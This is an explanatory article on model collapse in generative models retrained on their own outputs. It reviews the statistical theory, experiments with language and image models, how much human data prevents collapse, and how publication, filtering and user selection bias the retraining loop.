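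Seddik and colleagues also prove that each word's chance of being the sole survivor equals its original frequency. If many separate loops started from the human frequencies, about 70% would end with only "stove" and 30% with only "table". The lowest possible log-loss would then be zero in every loop, but the average frequency of "stove" across loops would still be 70%. A gradient toward predictability would instead push nearly all the loops toward "stove", because raising the probability of the likelier word lowers the entropy.

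Because n is the number of examples of one context, it can be tiny even in a corpus of a trillion tokens. The theorem treats every context separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters in many similar contexts, so examples from one can preserve alternatives in another. Real models should therefore lose variety more slowly than the theorem implies, though the theorem gives no way to calculate the difference.

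### The shrinking bell curve

Drift also narrows distributions of continuous quantities. Suppose each generation fits a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to n numbers and then draws n new numbers from the fitted curve. The *maximum-likelihood* fit, which has the lowest log-loss, uses the sample's own mean and takes the average squared distance from it as the variance. The sample mean is closer to these numbers than the true mean is, so the estimated variance is slightly too small, on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance.

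With n = 100, each generation keeps an average of 99% of the variance, so after 100 generations an average of 0.99^100, or about 37%, remains. A few runs with much larger values raise this average, so most runs end below it, and half retain less than about 13% of the original variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant, but the variance of an individual run still shrinks toward zero. The same happens to a quantity that is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. Its expected value never changes, but one increase and one decrease leave it at 0.75 of its original size. With the unbiased estimate and n = 100, the median run retains about 36% of its variance after 100 generations.

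Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the fitted distribution's variance converges to zero with probability 1, even when every estimate is unbiased. The mean drifts away from its original value, and the expected distance between the original and fitted distributions grows without limit.

Suresh and colleagues prove an upper bound on how long the narrowing takes. For n = 100, their bound guarantees a 90% chance that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is below a tenth of its original value after about 1,840 generations. The median run reaches that point in about 450 generations. Both times grow roughly in proportion to n, so large samples delay this kind of collapse for a long time.

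Estimator bias speeds up the narrowing, as the difference between 13% and 36% shows. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that this bias also worsens the loss of diversity in deep generative models, and that removing it slows the loss.

### The founding study

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, which *Nature* published in revised form in 2024. In *early* collapse, a model loses information about rare events, which form the tails of the original distribution. In *late* collapse, the model barely resembles the original distribution and often has much less variance.

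They attribute collapse to three kinds of error. *Statistical approximation error*, which they consider the primary cause, comes from finite samples. *Functional expressivity error* arises when no model in the available class can represent the data. *Functional approximation error* comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias in the optimizer or an unsuitable training objective.

Their language experiment used OPT-125M, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it (continued its training) on WikiText-2. They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they fine-tuned the next model on it. They repeated this for nine generations in each of five runs, always using blocks of the original text as prompts.

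They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average log-loss, on human text from WikiText-2 that they had kept out of training. Fine-tuning on the original text lowered it from 115 to 34, equivalent to a log-loss of 3.53. They then compared two conditions:

| | No original text kept | 10% of original text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the training data | 5 | 10 |
| Reported change in perplexity | Rise of 20 to 28 points | Minor rise |
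| Scale of the plot by generation | 35 to 60 | 32 to 42 |

The phrase "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" must mean an increase, since perplexity starts at 34 and performance gets worse. Perplexity therefore rises to between 54 and 62, or a log-loss of about 4.0 to 4.1. The values for individual generations appear only in the study's plots.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text, because the number of passes also differed. The experiment is also a poor test of drift, because the models wrote with *beam search*, which favors likely text in every generation, whatever the size of the dataset. None of the three kinds of error covers this bias, which arises because beam search extends several candidate continuations at once, here five, and keeps those with the highest total probability.

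Shumailov and colleagues scored the generated text with the first model. In later generations, more of the text had low perplexity, but some of it was much less likely than anything the first model would have written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. To check whether repetition alone explained the damage, the researchers penalized repeated phrases during generation. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

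Wang and colleagues found a more severe decline. Perplexity on the original corpus rose with every generation. After fine-tuning on human data, later generations did no better on other language tasks than a model that had started from random parameters. Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that every model that writes one token at a time must collapse.

The argument represents a model's errors as extra, non-negative counts added to the corpus. Any set of probabilities can be represented this way if the extra counts are large enough, so the fact that they are non-negative does not show that the errors have a consistent direction. The claim also requires each generation to introduce new errors. A perfect learner trained on unlimited text sampled at temperature 1 would introduce none, so each generation would reproduce the previous one indefinitely.

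### Losses of quality and diversity

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad and colleagues studied similar loops in generative models. They named the problem *Model Autophagy Disorder* (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease, which cattle catch by eating the remains of infected cattle. According to the summary in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*, precision (the quality of the outputs) and recall (how much of the variety in the real data they cover) both fell progressively.

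Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured several kinds of variety in text over six generations. They trained OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as the one Shumailov and colleagues used, to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the base model. The first learned from human text, and each later one learned from the previous generation's output.

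The table gives three of their measures for human text and for the first and sixth generations. Lexical diversity is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. Syntactic diversity is the average distance between the grammatical structures of sentences, and semantic diversity is the average distance between their meanings, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Lexical diversity | Syntactic diversity | Semantic diversity |
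|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1, 68.5, 49.2 | 3.17, 1.65, 0.82 | 46.6, 47.2, 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0, 48.3, 29.5 | 4.52, 3.80, 4.10 | 40.4, 39.4, 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6, 44.2, 38.6 | 4.84, 4.23, 1.96 | 43.7, 41.4, 42.5 |

Lexical diversity fell in every task, while the variety of meanings changed little. Syntactic diversity dropped steeply for summaries and stories. For abstracts, it rose above the human level in the third generation before declining.

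Part of the lexical loss happened before any model had trained on generated text. In the story task, more than 80% of the total decline occurred between the human text and the first generation, so repeated retraining cannot have caused most of it.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls fastest in storytelling, the most creative task. Their results support this for syntactic diversity but not for lexical diversity, which fell from the first generation to the sixth by 13% for stories, 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. Because the sampling settings also differed between tasks, the effect of creativity can't be separated from that of sampling. The temperature was 0.7 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.3 for summaries. Truncation was most severe for summaries, where the model drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 10% of the probability.

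Guo and colleagues also used perplexity to check how well each model fitted its training data. In the story task, it fell from 14.1 in the first generation to 4.41 in the second and 2.70 in the sixth (log-losses of 2.65, 1.48 and 0.99). Most of the drop came when training switched from human stories to generated ones, which would make sense if text sampled at a low temperature is easier to predict. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, perplexity rose because they measured it on human text.

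### Finite samples, limited models and biased sampling

Experiments on model collapse often combine three causes that behave differently over time.

| Cause | Effect if samples were unlimited | Pattern across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite samples | None | Different runs lose different rare text |
| Limited model class | A distortion in the first generation, then no further change at temperature 1 | All runs have the same distortion |
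| Biased sampling | A shift in the same direction in every generation | All runs move toward likelier text |

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the effect of a limited model class by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The first fit merges the peaks, no matter how much data there is. Without other errors, later models stay the same as the first, because fitting a bell curve to data generated from a bell curve reproduces that curve.

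Biased sampling shifts the distribution again in each generation. At temperature 0.5, it nearly removed "table" from the kettle example within three generations, even with unlimited data. Drift takes much longer when there are many examples. So when collapse appears within a few generations of training on large datasets, biased sampling is more likely than drift to explain changes in common words and phrases.

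The best evidence for drift comes from count-based models. Suresh and colleagues fitted the observed frequencies in WikiText-2 directly and sampled from them, so finite sampling was the only source of error. Among the neural experiments, Srivastava's GPT-2 runs at temperature 1 come closest to this test, but he did not vary the sample size to measure how much of the vocabulary loss was due to drift.

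Researchers could separate the causes by repeating a retraining loop at temperature 1 with several batch sizes. If drift caused rare text to disappear, less would disappear as the batches grew, and different runs would lose different words. If just as much disappeared with larger batches, that would suggest a fault in the model or its training.

### What the diagnostics measure

Researchers define collapse differently, so the same loop can count as collapsed under one definition but not another. Seddik and colleagues' total collapse requires that only a single token remain. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) gives Alemohammad and colleagues' definition of MAD, which requires only that the expected distance from a reference distribution keep growing. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) also looks for growing deviation, but along one chosen dimension of the text at a time.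 A loop that settled at a slightly distorted distribution would have lost information permanently but would not keep getting worse.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 review by Xie and Hu, lists several warning signs. Frequent tokens become more probable, entropy falls, the number of distinct word sequences drops, and the model does worse on rare names and other uncommon material. Tests on rare material are the most direct check for early collapse, because an average over all text gives rare events little weight.

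Riis's diagnostic compares how often long token sequences appear in a corpus with how often a model using a shorter context would produce them. If the difference falls to zero, the longer context no longer helps to predict the text. Riis uses the diagnostic mainly to study the effects of selection.

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's outputs vary in meaning. A separate program turns each output into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The paper's main statistic is the logarithm of a determinant, which measures the volume the embeddings span. If the embeddings stop varying in some direction, the volume shrinks and the statistic falls sharply. Researchers can estimate the statistic from a sample of a model's outputs, without access to the model's parameters.

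They applied the statistic to 50 generations of a language model trained on technical text. It fell by 151 when each generation restarted from the same base model, and by 1,537 when each generation continued from its predecessor's parameters. In the second case, the decline sped up after about 20 generations. If the decline were spread evenly over the 384 dimensions, each dimension would lose about a third of its variance in the first case and 98% in the second.

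In this test on one dataset, carrying parameters forward made the contraction much worse. Gu and colleagues also tested a more cautious statistic, which allows for the most variety that the unexamined outputs could contain. It fell by 142 when parameters were not carried forward but by only 2.4 when they were, so it barely reflected the larger collapse.

A measure of meaning can also miss changes in wording, such as the loss of distinct word sequences in Guo and colleagues' news task.

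## How much human text prevents collapse

When each model trains only on the previous model's text, nothing restores the rare text that drift removes. Human text can restore it, and even a small amount in every generation stops a model's error from growing without limit. The remaining error depends on how much human text developers add, whether that text is new, and how closely the machine text resembles human text.

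### New human text in every generation

Take a single context, and measure a model's error as the average squared distance between its next-token probabilities and the human frequencies. With unlimited data, each retraining multiplies the model's deviation from the human distribution by the synthetic share, α, so it multiplies the squared deviation by α². A finite corpus adds sampling error. For large corpora of constant size, this gives

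new error = sampling error + α² × old error

The error settles at about S/(1 − α²), where S is the error from an all-human corpus of the same size. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove the exact version, which includes a small correction for corpus size, in *From Collapse to Improvement*.

| Synthetic share | Long-run error, relative to an all-human corpus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
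| 0.99 | 50 |

With no human text, the long-run error is S multiplied by the number of examples, because only one word survives. In the kettle example with 100 examples per generation, the error would rise from 0.0042 to 0.42. With 10% human text, it would stop rising at about 0.021.

If the corpora grow without limit and the human share never falls below some fixed minimum, the error goes to zero. The human share can even shrink toward zero, provided it shrinks slowly and the corpora grow quickly. For example, a human share of 1/t in generation t is enough if the corpora grow in proportion to t². Bakshi and Chakraborty also give a condition that guarantees improvement in every generation. It requires growth of about a third per generation if half of each corpus is new human text, and more than fivefold growth if only a tenth is.

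The equation above implies that a loop with new human text recovers from any starting error. At α = 0.5, each generation removes three quarters of the squared error above the long-run level. Recovery requires that people still write the lost material and that developers collect it. Xie and Hu write that recovery from model collapse is nearly impossible, which is true of a closed loop that has lost a word.

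Whether the human text is new also matters, because reusing a sample cannot correct its chance errors. Seddik and colleagues consider loops that reuse one fixed human sample, and conclude that developers must then choose the amount of synthetic data carefully to stay close to the original distribution.

### Keeping the original corpus

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where developers keep their human text but collect no more. It uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model trains on T real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Each model then labels the same inputs again, with new noise, to produce T more examples for the next model.

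The first model's expected squared error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Under replacement, the error after n generations is n times as large, a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues take from earlier work. If the data accumulate, the first model's error is multiplied only by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow.

Estimating an average produces the same sum and is easier to follow. Let the true average be μ, and suppose the first batch of data has an average of μ + e₁, where e₁ is its sampling error. The first model generates a second batch around that value, with a further error of e₂, so the second batch averages μ + e₁ + e₂. Training on both batches gives the second model an estimate of μ + e₁ + e₂/2. Its own output averages μ + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃, and the average of all three batches is

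μ + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3

The error of batch i has a weight of 1/i because that batch makes up 1/i of the corpus when it arrives. The errors are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on). Under replacement, the third estimate would be μ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃. Every error then has a weight of 1, so the variance grows by the same amount with each batch.

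The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated average, relative to the first model's error. "Replace, growing" means generation i trains on i batches, all from the latest model. The values for accumulating and subsampling come from extending the same calculation to a random sample of one batch from the archive, assuming large batches.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, growing | Accumulate | Accumulate and subsample |
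|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 2.90 |

Statisticians already knew that under replacement, a second-generation estimate, which is made from synthetic data, has twice the variance of one made from the real data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) credits a 2020 paper by Awan and Cai with pointing this out.

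The growing batches separate the effect of keeping old data from the effect of having more data. They slow the growth of the error to roughly the logarithm of the number of generations, but the error still has no upper limit. Faster growth in batch size can limit it. If batches grow in proportion to t^1.5, where t is the generation number, the sampling variances add up to a finite total. But *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example with a biased estimator in which t^1.5 is too slow and growth faster than t² is enough, because biases in the same direction add up directly, while independent errors partly cancel.

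Subsampling adds error to every model, and some of this error enters the archive through the model's output. Total error still levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's error, because each new batch is a smaller part of the archive than the one before. The archive also keeps rare text available. After nine rounds of publishing, a sentence that one person wrote once has a 10% chance of appearing in the next training sample. If that sample leaves it out, a later one can still include it, although the chance shrinks as the archive grows.

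### Tests with small language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested replacement and accumulation by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each later generation, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. The table gives log-loss on held-out stories from the original collection.

| Model | Temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
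|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

The first model's loss still rose, to 2.18 in generation 4, when the replacement datasets were as large as the accumulated ones. Accumulation therefore prevented the rise by keeping the original stories.

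The lower loss under accumulation may come from extra training rather than from new information in the generated stories. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, and the first model had seen each story only once. In a run on a fifth of the stories, training for three passes instead of one lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. That is about twice the 0.28 reduction that the one-pass model got from three rounds of accumulation.

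Log-loss on the original stories is also a poor test of whether a model's output has become narrower. In generation 4, a quarter of the corpus is original, so a model that learned this mixture perfectly would give every original story at least a quarter of its original probability. Its log-loss on a story would therefore rise by at most ln 4, or 1.39, which is only 0.007 per token for a story of 200 tokens. Yet three quarters of the stories it wrote could be as repetitive as text sampled at temperature 0.3. This may explain why the low temperature did so much damage under replacement and almost none under accumulation.

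An experiment with images shows a similar gap between what a model can represent and what it produces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. When they accumulated generated images alongside the real photographs, the test error rose slowly and the generated faces stopped showing details such as glasses, although the models could still reproduce glasses when reconstructing real photographs.

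### When a small synthetic share limits the gain from more data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from linear regression. They ask what happens when a training set grows while a fixed fraction of it is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. If n is the total number of examples and is much larger than d, the error on real data is approximately

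σ²d/n + α²c²

The first term is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. In the second term, c² is the average squared difference between the labels that the synthetic and real rules would give. The second term does not depend on n, so the error cannot fall below α²c². The table uses σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1.

| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
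| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

With 1% synthetic data, the damage is negligible at 10,000 examples, but at 100 million examples the error is about a hundred times what it would be with real data alone.

The abstract of *Strong Model Collapse* mentions a synthetic fraction of 1%, while a later summary in *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1%. Neither is a threshold for collapse, because any fixed share of mismatched data keeps the error above some minimum. A smaller share lowers that minimum, which then matters only with more data.

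Giving synthetic examples less weight does not make them useful in this setting, because the best weight approaches zero as n grows, which amounts to discarding them. Developers would also have to know which examples are synthetic.

Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million children's stories. They had it write new continuations at temperature 1, then trained new models on mixtures of the original stories and these continuations. Models trained with moderate amounts of synthetic text improved more slowly with additional training tokens. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but these runs did not reach that point.

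They also trained models of three depths on synthetic text alone. The deeper models had lower loss at first, but the shallower ones had lower loss after more training tokens. Synthetic text may therefore harm larger models more, although the theory also predicts conditions under which it harms them less.

In both sets of language experiments, larger language models wrote the "real" stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one set and Mixtral-8x7B in the other. The experiments therefore test whether a small model's output can replace a larger model's simple prose, which is probably easier than replacing the varied text that people write.

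### Why both results can be true

*Strong Model Collapse* keeps the mismatch, c², fixed while the dataset grows. In the accumulation result, the mismatch is the error of earlier models, which is small if the original corpus was large. That result shows only that error stays bounded over generations, not that additional data helps. After 100 generations of accumulation, the corpus in the averaging example is 100 times its original size, but the error is 1.63 times the first model's. If people had written the whole corpus, the error would be a hundredth of the first model's, so by comparison accumulation also loses nearly all the benefit of more data.

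The fixed mismatch disappears if each model's output replaces the older synthetic text and new human data keeps arriving, a case Dohmatob and colleagues also analyze. Each model then produces better synthetic data than its predecessor, and after many rounds the error approaches σ²d/n times 1/(1 − α²), which again falls as n grows. Bakshi and Chakraborty's result has the same multiplier.

In the simulations, this method did worse than training on the human part of the data alone. That is surprising because, with α = 0.5, the formula gives the mixture a long-run error of 1.33σ²d/n, lower than the 2σ²d/n from the human half alone. The mixture should do better in theory because its synthetic half carries information from earlier human samples. The simulations repeated the process only five times, so error left over from the poor initial synthetic data may explain the discrepancy. When human data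 is nearly absent, the error under the formula increases with every round.

The web probably contains two kinds of synthetic text. Pages that a model wrote in 2023 keep their original errors even as later models improve. Newer pages may come from better models, but low sampling temperatures and users' choices can still make their distribution differ from that of human text. Adding human text reduces the damage in both cases, but it removes the lower limit on error only if the mismatch between synthetic and human text, or the synthetic share of the training data, goes to zero.

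### The claim that one data point is enough

In May 2026, a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), reported that a single data point from the outside world could prevent model collapse "in all cases". The release described a study in *Physical Review Letters*. The study's preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), makes a narrower claim.

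The analysis covers *exponential families*, a class of probability distributions that includes coin flips and bell curves. Training one of these models by maximum likelihood sets its parameters so that certain averages under the model match those in the data. In each round, the model generates M examples, and developers add m examples from an outside source before training again, so "one data point" means one per round.

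Without outside data, the averages eventually drift to a value they cannot leave, just as drift in the kettle example eventually leaves only "stove" or only "table". One outside example prevents this even if M is very large. In the kettle example, sampling changes the probability of "stove" by a random amount with variance proportional to 1/M, and the outside example pulls that probability toward the human frequency by an amount also proportional to 1/M. Raising M weakens both effects equally, which slows the process without changing the long-run balance between them.

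"Prevent" therefore means that the model keeps moving within a stable range of distributions and does not get stuck. It does not mean that the model is accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues show that, in the long run, the relative probability of finding the model at parameters θ is

exp(−2m × D(q, θ))

where q is the outside distribution and D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the extra log-loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones on data from q. For a fair coin with m = 1, this formula makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.95 is then as likely as one that gives it 0.50.

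In the kettle example, the formula implies that the model's probability of "stove" averages 0.70, the correct value. It typically deviates from that by 0.26 with one human example per round, 0.10 with 10, and 0.03 with 100. In general, the retrained model is about as accurate as one trained once on 2m + 1 human examples, no matter how many examples the model adds. Bakshi and Chakraborty's result gives the same number when the human share is tiny.

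Jangjoo and colleagues also find that a *prior*, a preference for certain parameter values, can prevent collapse. Adding a prior is a form of regularization, like weight decay. But without outside data, the long-run distribution reflects only the prior, so the model keeps some variety but no information about human text. A prior also does not always prevent collapse. For a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, the exponential prior they tried failed, while outside data succeeded. They state that the outcome depends on the model, the prior and the outside distribution, a weaker claim than the press release's "in all cases".

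The main difficulty for language models is that one example covers very little. A sentence about a kettle contains no direct evidence about the names of medieval churches. If people use a word once in 10,000 tokens, and each generation includes one human token, the human data would include that word on average once every 10,000 generations. Developers need human examples from each context they want to preserve.

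The mathematics also assumes many examples for each parameter. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks are heavily *over-parametrized*, with far more parameters than this kind of theory allows. King's College London reports similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but leaves tests on larger networks to future work.

### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

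Some of the disagreement about how much human text is enough comes from different meanings of "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three define it by the model's loss on real data, as a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's output, which may lose its variance, lose its tails, lose or blur together distinct groups in the data, or include things the real distribution would never produce. The last is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

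In the regression example, accumulation avoids collapse if "collapse" means error that grows without limit, but not if it means any increase in error or a smaller gain from more data than real data would have brought.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a disagreement over one graph, which showed the error of an image generator trained on accumulating data. The error roughly doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

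A definition can also hide the cause of a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the bell-curve loop of Shumailov and colleagues, the curve gets further from the original because its mean wanders, not because it narrows. A fix that preserved only the tails would therefore not stop that distance from growing.

They also argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of old data, and that standard practice already avoids these conditions. They still consider the loss of rare material a serious threat. As evidence of standard practice, they note that Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Those totals make it implausible that a model's own output fully replaced the earlier data, but they don't show how many of the added tokens people wrote. Two of the authors,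 Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the two papers are not independent.

Researchers agree more about the remedy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls loss of diversity the defining risk of training on generated data, and says the standard mitigation is to keep using real human data.

### What frontier models show

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index kept rising through September 2026, while the machine-written share of the web kept growing. If collapse were already making the most capable models worse, their scores should have stalled or fallen.

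This is good evidence against a present collapse in capability, but much weaker evidence that machine text in the training data is harmless, because developers also changed their computing budgets, filters and later training stages. Scores could have risen faster with the same amount of purely human text, and *Strong Model Collapse* predicts this kind of loss. No one has published a comparison of otherwise identical frontier models trained with and without the machine text from the web.

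The benchmarks also mostly measure correctness, so they can fail to detect a loss of variety. A model that solves more mathematics problems may still use fewer phrasings or reproduce fewer obscure names. Testing successive models on rare material from before ChatGPT's release would be a better check.

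## What publication and filtering select for

Human text limits how far repeated retraining can shift a model, but selection can still shift it in a particular direction. People publish some outputs and discard others, and developers then filter the published text. These choices act as a reward even though the training program only minimizes log-loss.

### How selection turns log-loss into a reward

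Suppose a model writes text x with probability p(x), and x reaches the next corpus with weight w(x). The weight can be a chance of publication or an average number of copies. The machine-written part of the next corpus then has the distribution

q(x) = w(x)p(x)/W, where W = Σ w(x)p(x)

W is the average weight of the model's output. With the weights held fixed, the expected training update at the current model has the same form as for the weighted samples described earlier:

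Σ q(x) ∇log p(x) = (1/W) Σ w(x) ∇p(x) = ∇W/W

*Policy gradient* methods train a model to maximize its average reward. Since W is positive, they follow this same direction when the reward is w. The training program doesn't need to compute w, because the corpus already contains more of the favored text.

Suppose a model gives "stove", "table" and "floor" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and sentences ending in "floor" are twice as likely to be published. The weights are then 1, 1 and 2, and their average under the model, W, is 1.2. The average pushes on the three logits are −0.083, −0.05 and +0.133. The policy gradient gives −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16, each 1.2 times as large.

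If each new model matches its corpus exactly and there is no human text, the probabilities change as follows.

| | "Stove" | "Table" | "Floor" | Average weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| After one generation | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| After five | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.42 |

The average weight, W, rises each generation by the variance of w divided by W. In the first generation here, the rise is 0.16/1.2, or about 0.13. The average stops rising only when everything the model still writes has the same weight.

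Human text stops the process earlier. If people write half of each corpus and use the three words in the original proportions, "floor" settles at a probability of 0.37. If they write a tenth, it settles at 0.84.

### When selection rewards predictability

The entropy in the table first rises and then falls. "Floor" was the rarest word, so favoring it made the text harder to predict at first. After five generations, the text was much easier to predict because few alternatives were left. Prolonged selection for almost any trait can have this side effect, so a falling log-loss does not show that the selection favored predictability.

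A more direct test compares the published text with everything the model wrote, using that model's own probabilities. The published text has a lower average log-loss by

Cov(w, log p)/W

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. In the "floor" example it is negative, and the first batch of published text has a log-loss of 1.13, compared with 1.03 for the unselected output. Selection rewards predictability directly when the likelier outputs are also the ones that people or programs tend to keep.

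A *perplexity filter* can have the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. It scores each page with a language model and discards pages that the model predicts too poorly. Suppose a filter keeps each text with a chance proportional to p(x), the probability under the model that wrote it. The next model's distribution is then p(x)² rescaled, exactly as if users had sampled at temperature 0.5. Log-loss training on the unfiltered samples would, on average, have left the distribution unchanged.

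What the filter favors depends on which model scores the text. If developers use the latest model in the loop, the filter favors that model's habits, whatever they are. If they use an older model trained only on human text, the filter favors text to which that model assigns high probability, and a new phrase gets no advantage from being common in recent machine text.

### Systems that always give the likeliest answer

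A system that outputs only its most likely answer applies an extreme version of this filter before anyone sees the text. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that tags photographs of female health workers. The photographs don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, but people tagged two thirds of them "nurse". If the program always chooses the most likely tag, it tags every new photograph "nurse", and the next model trains on those tags. Sampling from the program's predicted probabilities would instead tag two thirds of them "nurse", matching the human tags.

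They also limit how far a bias can grow if all the data accumulate. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Suppose that the bias of any model's output differs from that of its training data by at most δ, on average. Its difference from the human bias then never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m

If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if they label a tenth, it is 10δ. An accurate model has a small δ if it samples its answers, but not necessarily if it always chooses the most likely one. In the photograph example, δ would be at least a third. The theorem assumes that the model does not influence which photographs people take, so it does not cover cases where people post some kinds of pictures more than others.

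In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, feedback was stable for an image classifier with skewed labels but amplified gender bias in a program that labeled people's roles in pictures. When language models continued toxic prompts, toxicity and repetition grew, much more under beam search than under sampling. Taori and Hashimoto then made beam search more stable by training a model until it overfitted its data. Earlier research found that classifiers that fit their training data perfectly often reproduce the proportions of uncertain labels, even though they choose only one label each time.

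Machine translation can lose grammatical forms in a similar way. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier work in which systems translating "president" into French favored the masculine "président" over the feminine "présidente". The feminine plural "présidentes" vanished in those experiments. It is sometimes the only correct form, but a system that chooses likely forms cannot distinguish rare forms that are needed from mistakes that are also rare.

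### Users who choose among several outputs

Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, contains only pictures that users enlarged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when models retrain on outputs that people have selected this way.

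In their theory, a user sees K outputs and chooses one with probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much users like that output. If e^r is 2 for "floor" and 1 for the other two words, a choice between two outputs raises the frequency of "floor" from 0.20 to 0.25, and a choice among four raises it to 0.29. As K grows, the frequency approaches 0.33, the value in the table above. No output can become more than K times as frequent in one round, so offering fewer alternatives weakens the selection.

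Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for a perfect learner with unlimited data, the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. If the original model can already produce the best-liked outputs, the loop converges to a model that produces only those outputs, in their original proportions. The final model therefore keeps some variety if several outputs tie for best-liked.

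They also show that this process is closely related to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for tuning chatbots. RLHF maximizes a score fitted to human preferences, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. When users choose from very many alternatives, t rounds of retraining produce the same distribution as RLHF with β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every generation, even though no developer has fitted a score or chosen to optimize one.

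Human data limits the change here too. If the loop starts from the human distribution and the synthetic share stays below 1/K, where K is the number of alternatives, the theorem limits how far the model can move from that distribution at every round. With four alternatives, the share must stay below 25%, and at 10% the Kullback-Leibler divergence per output is at most 0.41. At 25% or above, the theorem gives no limit, though other factors might still prevent collapse.

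Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a generator produced 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500 through simulated choices. When the choices favored images that a classifier recognized as airplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds.

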